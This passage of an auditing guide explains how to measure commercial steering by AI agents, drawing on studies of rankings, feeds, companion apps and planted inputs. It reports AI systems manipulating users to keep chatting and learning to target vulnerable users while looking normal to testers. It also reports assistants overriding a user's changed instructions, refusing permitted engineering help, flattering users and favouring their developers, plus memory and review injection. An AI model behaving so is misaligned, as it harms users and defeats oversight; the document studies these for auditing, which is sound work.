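The first position gets a weight of 1 / log₂ 2, or 1. The second gets 0.63, and the third gets 1 / log₂ 4, or 0.5. An option's exposure is its average weight over all runs, with zero for any run in which it doesn't appear. If Northline is third in every run without the partner line and first in every run with it, its exposure doubles from 0.5 to 1. The flights that were first and second fall to 0.63 and 0.5. An auditor who recorded only which flights appeared would miss these changes, because the list contains the same flights.

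The weight reflects an assumption about how people read. Someone listening to a spoken answer may remember only the first flight, in which case the logarithmic weight counts later flights too heavily. With 1/rank, another common weight, the same move would triple Northline's exposure. It's best to choose a weight before the test, also report results under a second one, and distrust any finding that holds under only one.

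Counting words gives a crude measure of emphasis. If an answer has 60 words on Northline and 15 on Lakeshore, Northline gets 80% of the description. But 40 of those 60 words might be a warning about delays, so the auditor also marks each sentence as favourable or unfavourable, and as relevant or irrelevant to the traveller's request. An auditor who only counted words would miss an agent that gives both airlines equal space but describes Northline's legroom and Lakeshore's cancellation fee.

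To measure what the agent leaves out, the auditor writes down the traveller's criteria in advance, for instance the cheapest nonstop flight that arrives by noon. During each run she collects the full list of flights from the booking services, so she knows which available flight best met those criteria.

Omission rate = runs in which the user's best available option is absent / all runs

Suppose the agent leaves out the best flight in 90 of 200 answers with the partner line and in 30 of 200 without it. The line then raises the omission rate from 15% to 45%, an increase of 30 percentage points.

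An agent that named three of twelve flights at random would omit the best one 75% of the time, so an omission rate of 45% is better than chance, but an agent that applied the criteria correctly would almost never omit it. Omitting a flight that is $2 cheaper than the best one shown also counts as much as omitting one that is $90 cheaper, unless the auditor sets a minimum difference or reports the average loss.

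### Steering through questions

An auditor can specify what a simulated traveller wants, but a deployed agent has to find out, often by asking. The agent's choice of question can favour a sponsor even if the step that ranks the products receives no information about sponsorship.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this on simulated shoppers. Each case has two products with scores out of ten on three attributes. One product is better on the first attribute, the other is better on the second, and they score the same on the third. The shopper has fixed weights θ for the attributes, which add up to 1. If both products are within her budget, the value of product a to her is

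U(a) = Σ θⱼ × vⱼ/10 − (price of a − lower of the two prices)/400

where vⱼ is the product's score on attribute j. One model asks her a single question that compares two attributes, and she answers honestly. A separate recommender then receives the products, the question and the answer, but not the name of the sponsor.

Li gives an example with headphones. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9 on the first attribute (say, sound), 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6 on the same attributes. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper puts 68% of her weight on sound and 22% on comfort, and another does the reverse. Both put 10% on battery life, so both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. B is the better choice for the second shopper, for whom it is worth 0.801 and A 0.530, but the first would be better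 off with A, which is worth 0.760 to her, compared with 0.525 for B. The two conversations are identical, so nobody who read them could tell which shopper had received bad advice.

The experiment compared three instructions to the model that writes the question. The neutral instruction was to ask a useful question about the trade-off. The soft one added that the platform benefits from one product, but that the model should remain helpful. The targeted one was to ask about the sponsor's strongest attribute and the attribute on which the products tie, and to leave out the rival's strength.

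Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsor 40% of the time after neutral questions, 40% after soft ones and 70% after targeted ones. Targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none, with an average loss of 0.055 over all 40. A simple statistical recommender without a language model produced nearly the same loss, which suggests the damage came from what the questions left out and a better recommender would not have prevented it. The soft instruction changed no choices, and the model still asked about both of the attributes that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases when given that instruction.

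A language model then judged 20 of the targeted conversations. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the shopper had said, including five in which the shopper lost more than 0.05. But it judged that the question had not covered the trade-off in any of the 20. An auditor who checks only whether a recommendation follows from the conversation could therefore miss this kind of steering completely, so auditors need to score the questions separately.

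#### The certificate

Li also built a safeguard called a certificate. It calculates the most that each option could fall short of the shopper's best choice, across every set of weights that fits her answer. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, and certifies it only if that shortfall is 0.05 or less.

In the headphones example, a shopper who answers "comfort" could still care only about sound, in which case she would lose 0.53 by getting B. If she cared only about comfort, she would lose 0.57 by getting A, so neither pair passes. If the agent had instead asked about sound and comfort, and she had answered "sound", A would pass. The worst case for A would then be a shopper who values the two equally and cares nothing about battery life, and she would lose about 0.02.

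The guarantee holds only if the shopper answers honestly and her preferences follow the formula exactly. Under those conditions it never failed, but it wasn't very useful. It certified 34 of the 40 recommendations after neutral questions and only 16 after targeted ones. The sponsor was the best choice in 16 cases, but only four of those were certified after a targeted question. Whenever a recommendation wasn't certified, the agent asked a second, neutral question. Shoppers then did as well on average as if the agent had asked the neutral question first.

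These results don't show an effect on people. Li invented the weights and the formula, so a loss of 0.055 isn't an amount of money or satisfaction. All the product categories share one template, and the shoppers say nothing beyond their answer to one question. A real shopper might ask how the headphones sound, which would undo the steering. Or she might start to see comfort as the main issue because the agent raised it, which would make the effect larger. The agent asked the harmful questions because it was explicitly told to hide the rival's strength, so the study doesn't estimate how often commercial agents ask such questions.

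Li suggests that researchers who can't study people look next at whether agents suppress options, since that may be easier to verify. An auditor can check this with the omission rate, because calculating it requires only the list of available options and a simulated user whose preferences she has fixed.

### What feed experiments contribute

Social media feeds offer better evidence about real people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 with 806 users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants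 then went through both sets in random order and, for each tweet, said whether they wanted to see others like it.

The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. The standard deviation here measures how much the recent tweets varied among themselves. Readers wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. People can evidently spend time on posts they would rather not see.

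Milli and colleagues also built a third list by sorting the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what each reader said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With so few tweets to choose from, the list could hardly have included many polite tweets from the other side. Even so, an auditor who treats people's stated wishes as the ideal should expect some people to want a one-sided view.

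A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It used a language model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 American users. Users' own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

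Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The researchers haven't tested this explanation experimentally, but it gives an auditor a reason to ask how an agent's developer interprets a long conversation, because a user who keeps replying may be correcting the agent's mistakes.

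#### Changing the order for real users

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the order of people's feeds and measured the effect. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic opinion. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down for some users and inserted more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

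Users who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects are small, and the 95% intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first group). The first group also reported less anger while scrolling and the second group reported more, but neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. The final version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also reports a shift of about two points. A later experiment with several alternative ranking algorithms, described in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, moved polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations.

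Moving the flagged posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, even though Northeastern University quoted a co-author, Chenyan Jia, as saying "We didn't remove anything." An agent could similarly list an option so low that users rarely see it. Also, 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made, so auditors will probably learn little by asking users whether an agent has changed what they see.

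The effect of a calmer feed on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

#### Where agents differ from feeds

An auditor can borrow methods from both experiments. She can mix the agent's five flights with the top five from a plain sort by price and, without telling travellers where each flight came from, ask which ones they would have wanted to see. With a browser extension, she can also change what consenting users see without the operator's cooperation.

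The extension is harder to use on an agent, though, because software can shuffle separate posts more easily than an agent's answer, which is usually continuous text in which one sentence refers to another. Moving Lakeshore to the top may mean rewriting the whole answer, and the new wording could have its own effect. An auditor can avoid this by testing agents that show products as separate cards, or by building a test agent that lets her control the order of the products.

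A feed also provides a natural baseline, since anyone can sort posts by time. Treatments and hotels have no comparable order, so the auditor has to choose a baseline and justify it. The auditor also may not know what the agent left out, and a traveller who asks what else is available gets the answer from the same agent.

The measured effects don't transfer to people choosing a flight from an agent's one short answer. They describe how Americans felt about the other party in an election year, after seeing many posts a day. It is hard to guess even whether the agent's effect would be larger or smaller. People may care less about flights than about politics, but unlike people reading a feed, they have asked for advice.

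### Keeping people in the conversation

Agents also influence what people do next by suggesting next steps, so the auditor records where each suggestion leads. If 70 of 100 flight conversations end with a suggestion and 56 of those suggestions lead to a partner's hotels, 80% of the suggestions serve the partner. Some of them would have appeared without the partnership, so this figure needs a baseline too.

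Sometimes the suggestion comes after the user has said she is finished. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this moment in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the replies to 200 goodbyes on each of six apps.

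On five of the apps, the companion tried to keep the user there in 37.4% of its replies. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it hinted at something the user would miss, implied that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, so they weren't a response to a long relationship.

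De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three other chatbot datasets. If the five apps had similar farewell rates, such a reply would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different services, but it reflects what users encounter better than 37.4% does.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The software chose one of six replies at random, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

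| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| The companion says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

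People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Their ratings linked the extra time after the "one more thing" reply to curiosity, and the extra messages after all five tactics to anger. They gave these ratings after the chat, so this explanation is less certain than the times and counts. But the researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and found that many people were being polite to the software and that 75% of the conversations included the user saying again that they wanted to leave.

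An auditor who relied on complaints would miss the most effective tactic, which is to hint that there is more to say. Among people who kept writing, only 4% reacted badly to a companion that did this, compared with 33% for one that described grabbing their arm. The tactic also resembles ordinary selling. An agent that asks a traveller, "Before you go, shall I check hotels near your meeting?" may be making a useful offer, or it may be trying to reopen a conversation that the traveller had closed.

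De Freitas and colleagues chose to study AI companions rather than general assistants, so their rates aren't evidence about travel or shopping agents. But an auditor can easily repeat the test on those agents by ending each conversation with "thanks, that's all", counting the replies that introduce something new, and repeating the goodbye to see whether the agent accepts it the second time.

### Messages the user did not ask for

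An agent's decisions about when to message someone unprompted are hard to observe from outside, because a user who gets no message doesn't know whether the agent considered sending one.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) therefore read the source code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects. They mainly compare four companions with four assistants that use much the same machinery. A timer starts the model while the user is away, and the model decides what to do. They didn't run the software, so they can describe what developers built but not how often it sends messages or how people react.

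The assistants generally needed a useful reason to send a message. GAIA, for example, acts unprompted only on explicit reminders or tasks it is tracking, not on plans the user merely mentioned. For the companions, the relationship could be reason enough. Miru treats a long silence as a reason to greet the user. Feng and colleagues point out that a person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a bare "thinking of you" message isn't offered as help, and ignoring it may feel like a snub.

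Whether an agent stays quiet depends on what enforces the limit. The assistant Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and the companion N.E.K.O pauses contact after a goodbye. Both enforce these limits in code, so the model can't override them. GAIA's prompt tells the model to stop without notifying the user if a background run starts by mistake, but no code enforces this. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model outputs a specific marker for silence. An auditor who receives an unwanted message at 3 a.m. may therefore have found a bug, a model that ignored its instructions or a system working as its developer intended.

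The systems differ just as much in how they handle refusals. If a user declines a game in N.E.K.O, the next invitation comes later. In Leon, an assistant, a model classifies whether the reply was a refusal, and if so, Leon makes similar suggestions less often. The model could classify a reply such as "maybe later" either way. Miru writes the user's reactions into its record of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows her that record. A "no" can therefore affect how the companion treats her for months, while she can't check or correct what it recorded.

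The same question arises for memory in general. GAIA stores only what the user said, not the assistant's claims, so the assistant's old suggestion of Northline is less likely to be mistaken for the traveller's own preference. Miru also stores the model's impressions of the traveller.

Knowing how an AI companion works doesn't necessarily change how people experience its messages. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Most described their relationship with the software as romantic. One had set the timer that woke her companion, which then looked up a school she had once regretted not attending. She said the waking was programmed, but what he wanted to do was "something he decided at that moment." Ten enthusiasts can't represent ordinary users, but their accounts are a reason to doubt that explaining a timer on the settings page will be enough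 to stop people from reading intentions into a message.

An auditor without access to the code has to observe the agent's behavior over time. She can open two sets of identical accounts with an AI travel agent, have one set refuse hotel offers on the first day, and record every message for a month. If the accounts that refused receive three offers each and the others receive twelve, the refusal reduced the offers but didn't stop them. She should also record when the offers arrive, since some agents may pause for a week and then resume.

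Auditing a morning briefing takes a further step, because the user hasn't asked a question that defines what is relevant. The auditor can give a test account a calendar, an inbox and a booked flight, and decide beforehand what any adequate briefing must include, such as a gate change. She can then calculate the omission rate for those items and the exposure of everything else. If a briefing omits the gate change but puts a partner's hotel offer first, she has a specific failure to investigate.

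## Finding which part of the system caused the influence

A test agent might open its morning briefing with a partner's hotel offer and leave out a gate change. This failure could have several causes. The operator may have told the agent to feature partners, the agent's notes from an earlier trip may mention the hotel, or a booking service may have listed it first. Each cause needs a different fix. To find the cause, the auditor removes or swaps one component at a time and reruns the task with everything else unchanged.

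| Component | How the auditor takes it out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | She replaces it with a neutral sentence of about the same length | Only the operator can edit the prompt of a deployed product |
| Memory | She deletes one entry, or repeats the request from a fresh account | A fresh account also lacks everything else in the old one |
| Retrieved pages | She saves the pages from one run and feeds them back with one page changed | Consumer apps do their own searching |
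| Tool results | She replays a recorded result without the paid item | She needs a copy of what the tool returned |
| Conversation history | She makes the same request in a new conversation | Parts of the old conversation may survive in memory |
| The model | She sends the same inputs to another model | Two models differ in many ways at once |

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) applied this method to agents that book things for people on a simulated platform. Each of 192 situations has a control version and nine variants, and each variant changes one component, such as an outdated memory entry, a sponsored ranking or a review with planted instructions. In one variant, the user adds a requirement halfway through the task. The interruption alone might make an agent do worse, so Liu also ran a variant in which the user interrupts only to repeat the old requirement. Auditors should include similar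 controls, because removing a component usually changes something else as well.

Across 17 open-weight models, forms that asked for unneeded personal data cut the success rate by 14 points, and the planted reviews cut it by 8. Sponsored rankings barely changed it. But Liu's sponsored variant both moves a product to the top of the page and labels it "Sponsored". Position and label had opposite effects in the ACES experiments, so the small change could be the sum of two larger effects that cancel out.

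### When two causes don't add up

Suppose an agent recommends the airline Northline in 30% of runs with no special inputs. The auditor suspects two inputs of raising that rate, an instruction in the system prompt to favour Northline and a stored note that the traveller likes the airline. She tests the agent with neither input, with each one alone, and with both, which statisticians call a factorial design. The figures are invented.

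| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 30% | 35% |
| With the instruction | 50% | 70% |

The instruction alone adds 20 points and the note alone adds 5. Together they add 40, which is 15 more than the sum. This extra amount is the interaction:

70 − 50 − 35 + 30 = 15

This may be because the note gives the agent a justification for following the instruction. The effect of each cause now depends on whether the other is present. Removing only the instruction from the full system produces a fall of 35 points, and removing only the note produces a fall of 20. Together these add up to 55 points, which is more than the whole shift.

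To divide the 40 points, the auditor can add the two causes in each possible order and average the points each one adds. The instruction adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its credit is 27.5. The note adds 5 if first and 20 if second, so its credit is 12.5. The credits add up to 40 because the method splits the interaction equally. Economists call this credit the Shapley value, and it extends to any number of causes.

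An equal split is a convention, though, and it can mislead an operator who wants to know how much a repair will change. Deleting the instruction would lower Northline's share by 35 points, not 27.5. The auditor should publish all four rates and use the credits only when somebody needs a single division of responsibility.

Removing one component at a time can also miss causes. If the instruction and the note each raised the rate to 70% on their own, and the rate was still 70% with both, removing either one would leave it at 70%, and the auditor might conclude that neither was a cause.

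Interactions take more data to measure than ordinary effects. With 200 runs in each of the four cells, the 95% interval is about 21 to 34 points for the instruction's credit and 2 to 28 points for the interaction. Testing all 32 combinations of five suspected causes would take 6,400 runs at that rate. An auditor can run a carefully chosen half of the combinations, but she must then assume that the more complicated interactions are negligible.

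*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a real interaction. The researchers gave models the names of two AI systems and a list of good and bad words, and asked for one of the names after each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o answered in its own favour against Claude 90% of the time. Through the API, it did so 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91%. When the line identified it as Claude, the figure fell to 0.4%.

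Mentioning ChatGPT in the prompt isn't enough to explain this, because the line "You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect. Training seems to have produced a preference for whatever the model identifies itself as, and the prompt gives it that identity. Nobody can measure how much each contributes, because there is no untrained GPT-4o to use as a baseline. The percentages come from a 2025 study of a word game, so they don't apply to shopping. But an auditor who tested only the API would have reported no self-preference, even though the model people were using on the website had a strong one.

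### The operator's instruction and the conversation

The study of sponsored flights showed that even a suggestion in the system prompt can lead a model to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reproduced that work on twelve models, attributes the effect to the special position of the system prompt, whose instructions can take priority over the user's. It also reports that users can defeat the sponsored recommendations with a prompt of thirty tokens (words or parts of words) that asks for a table. If so, the effect of the operator's suggestion depends on how the user phrases her request.

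An operator can also influence recommendations by assigning the agent a role, such as working for the shop. Wadi and Ma examined this in a second 2026 study, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*. According to Li, they varied whom a shopping agent acts for, and according to the study's subtitle, role assignment induces sponsorship bias. In ACES, where the agents shopped for the customer, a sponsored tag made a product less likely to be chosen. An auditor can test whether this effect reverses by changing only the sentence that tells the agent whom it serves. If the agent then chooses the sponsored product more often, the role is a cause, even though the prompt gives no instruction about sponsors.

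The user's earlier messages are a separate cause. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied conversations in which a user changes direction. Six models broadly kept to the position that the earlier conversation supported. Some did this by resisting the new instruction, and others by producing something different from what the user had asked for.

In a further experiment with 360 people, the assistant in one condition was told to write a cancellation letter but wrote a suspension letter instead. In that condition, 75.0% of participants sent the letter, including 11 who still said they intended to cancel. An operator who counted completed tasks would have recorded these as successes.

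Yang also collected public complaints about assistants. In one, an engineering student reported that an assistant refused to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project when he was logged in, but helped in detail when he was logged out. Anyone can make this comparison, and it is a good first check on whether an account's history affects the answers. It isn't conclusive, because two single answers could differ by chance and logging out changes more than the history. Yang treats the role of history in this case as unresolved.

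### Planted memories

Companies have tried to add instructions favouring themselves to assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers reviewed links in email over 60 days and found at least 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The companies were all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. Typically, clicking a button to summarise a web page also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

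These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier behaviours stopped after it added protections to its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for such links, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. Still, the count shows that ordinary companies consider the method worth trying.

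To test a suspicious note, the auditor deletes it and repeats the request. In the invented example, deleting the note about Northline lowers the airline's share from 70% to 50%. This shows that the note affects the result, but not where it came from. The share would fall by the same amount whether the traveller stated the preference herself, the agent recorded its own earlier suggestion, or a website planted the note. To identify the source, the auditor needs the date of the entry and the conversation or page from which the agent stored it.

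### Tools and pages that carry someone else's interests

An agent's tools may be biased even when its operator is neutral. In *Ads for Agents*, Shahrooz Pouryousef and colleagues examined servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. In November 2026, 101,363 server addresses answered without a password. Of these, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored.

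This rate is low, but it counts addresses without accounting for how many people use each one. It also leaves out nearly 160,000 addresses that required credentials. The researchers didn't test what the model did with the ads, which determined whether any reached a user.

They did find that the ads depend on the question. When they repeated a query, the ads overlapped by 94% on average. When they kept the topic but asked as a buyer, the overlap fell by 40 percentage points. An auditor who asks only how dishwashers work could therefore miss the ads that a dishwasher buyer's agent receives.

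Many of the ads are affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator a commission on a sale. The operator may add such a link to a result that would have appeared anyway, in which case the commission has no influence on the recommendation. To check, the auditor replays the recorded result twice, once with the affiliate code removed from the link and once with the whole item removed. If only removing the item changes the recommendation, the code itself had no effect. The commission may still have affected which items the tool returned, so the auditor has to ask the operator about that.

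Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its operator or the providers of its tools, by changing the text that the agent retrieves. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) measured how planted phrases affected models' accuracy in choosing the right option. Instructions to choose a particular option reduced accuracy by up to 46% for products and up to 39% for job candidates. Claims that an authority endorsed an option also reduced accuracy, but a claim that a candidate already had another offer didn't.

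Less obvious edits can also influence an agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites research on recommenders built on language models, in which changing only an item's title raised its exposure but hardly changed their overall performance. An operator who monitors only average quality would therefore miss this effect. The auditor can find it by giving the agent the same product with its old and new titles, as the ACES researchers did with descriptions.

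### Preferences that remain when every input is neutral

Suppose the auditor removes the instruction, clears the memory, randomises the order and supplies two flights with identical details, but the agent still recommends Northline more often than Lakeshore. The cause is then probably something the model learned in training. She can check this by swapping the names. If the agent picks the same flight in 60% of runs when it is called Northline and 40% when it is called Lakeshore, the name makes a difference of 20 percentage points.

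Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, did this with the websites that products, hotels and academic papers come from. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests and let them search the web. Real search results differ in quality, so the researchers had a language model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, without showing it where the item came from. They then compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated every list so that each item appeared once in each position.

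From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each site, with 0 for the average site, and turned it into a preference score:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

The score is the expected difference between how often the agent selects an item from this site and how often it selects a comparable item from an average site. The parameter ν allows for ties, in which the agent selects both items or neither. With β = 0.5 and ν = 2, for example, the score is about 0.12, so the agent selects the site's items about 12 percentage points more often.

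All 12 models favoured Walmart, with scores between 11 and 25 points, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided its competitor Expedia. These preferences often outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse one in a median of 68% of cases across models and domains. It did so in 2% of cases when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

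Items that meet the same listed requirements can still differ in other ways, such as the quality of the photos or the returns policy. So Song and colleagues also hid the web addresses and site names, which weakened the agents' preferences. When they changed only the site name on an item, agents selected it more often with a favoured site's name than with an avoided one's, so the name itself has an effect.

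An agent may also use a name to infer missing facts. If Northline is more punctual than Lakeshore and the listing doesn't mention punctuality, an agent that prefers Northline may be making a sensible guess. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced the models' reliance on the source. An auditor can add punctuality figures to both flights and repeat the swap, and any preference that remains is harder to defend.

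Comparing models is easier than swapping names, but it reveals only the preferences that differ between models. For 10 of the 12 most common sites, no model favoured the site while another avoided it. An auditor who sent the same request to several models and found that they agreed might mistake a shared bias for neutrality.

### Whether models favour their own developers

One obvious learned preference to check for is a preference for the developer's own products, which the Latent Space survey found among coding agents. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of prompts for detecting manipulative design, tests for it with questions such as which AI model is the most advanced. A model that names its own maker may be right, so this answer alone doesn't show a preference.

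*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared each model's ranking of AI products with the products' scores on performance benchmarks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed their own company's products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the benchmark scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency to do this. A shift of 0.2 is equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. This estimate is only as reliable as the benchmarks, which may not capture everything that makes a product suitable.

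Comparing a model's answers to prompts that differ only in a company's name avoids the need for a benchmark. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user say that she was thinking of investing in a named AI company and ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability, which favours investing, when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini models were slightly less favourable when the company was Google.

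The named company could legitimately affect the answer if a model interpreted the question as being about that investment. So the researchers also asked about a tweet that merely tagged a company, where this explanation doesn't apply, and got similar results.

In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus than to those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

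Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first. Their results also don't match those of Dubash and Friedler, who found the strongest self-promotion at OpenAI. The two teams asked different questions and used different baselines, so both could be right. An auditor who wants to know whether a shopping assistant favours its developer's products has to test that assistant on those products.

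A preference for a company's name is also different from a preference for text its models write. Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer product descriptions written by language models more strongly than people do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed their data to test whether each model most favours text from its own developer's models. This is again a test for an interaction, because some models may write text that every model favours, and some may favour all machine-written text. A same-developer preference would have to appear as an increase beyond these two effects when the writing and choosing models share a developer.

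The analysis found no such extra, though it had a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. A seller who has a model rewrite its listings may therefore gain with agents from several developers at once. The analysis's author discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the results from public data.

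### What training rewards

Training can create an unintended preference. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of items and rewarded them for choosing the better one. When the better item came from one site more often than from another, the models learned to prefer that site because its name helped predict the right answer. Training on balanced pairs reduced an existing preference.

A model that has learned this kind of shortcut has no reason to change what the user wants. Other training objectives do provide one, and an auditor can look for it with the diagrams that Carroll and colleagues use to trace incentives. These are called causal influence diagrams, and Tom Everitt and co-authors call an incentive of this kind an "instrumental control incentive". A travel agent's diagram might contain this path:

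recommendation today → traveller's liking for Northline → booking next month → reward

If the developer rewards the agent for all bookings over a year, the agent has an incentive to make the traveller like Northline. If the reward depends only on today's booking, the agent has no incentive to influence later ones, though it may still have an incentive to mislead her today. An auditor with access to training records should therefore check both what the developer rewarded and over what period.

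Developers can remove such an incentive by limiting what the system can do or by penalising influence. They can also hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain user traits, such as tastes. One weakness of the diagrams is that somebody has to decide what to include. It is often hard to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and a diagram that leaves out a relevant feature also leaves out the incentive to change it.

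In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others tested whether language models learn to act on such an incentive. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved normally with the rest. Some attempts to prevent this made the manipulation subtler. If an auditor tested such a model on 50 randomly chosen users, there would be more than a one in three chance that none of them came from the vulnerable 2%.

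A milder example comes from a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update also included several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that their combination might have caused the problem.

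### Causes and intentions

An auditor who traces a shift to a line in the system prompt doesn't yet know why somebody wrote it. The operator may have wanted to push travellers towards a partner, or an employee may have listed the partners so the agent could answer questions about loyalty points. A planted memory points to a different party, since the operator may be as unaware of it as the traveller is.

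A model may learn a preference in training without anyone choosing it. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compares language models with shops, where a category manager decides which brands go on the shelf. A model also presents a short list of brands, but nobody has explicitly selected them. The 12 models that favour Walmart could have acquired that preference from an uneven set of training examples, without anyone paying for it or making a decision about Walmart.

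To show that someone intended the influence, an auditor needs different evidence, such as a contract, an internal message or a record that the operator compared two versions and kept the one that sold more. The auditor's own report can create some of this evidence, because an operator that reads it then knows about the bias. If the same test gives the same result six months later, the operator can't claim it didn't know.

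## Checking whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones

When an agent recommends a flight or a drug, it adds a sentence or two about why. If those reasons were reliable, an auditor could read them to find the cause of a recommendation, instead of testing for it by removing suspected causes one at a time, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

A study of drug advertising gives grounds for doubt. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four named drugs for a patient. Some runs included a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case and changed nothing else. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug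 in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it. The study's four experiments produced 258,559 responses.

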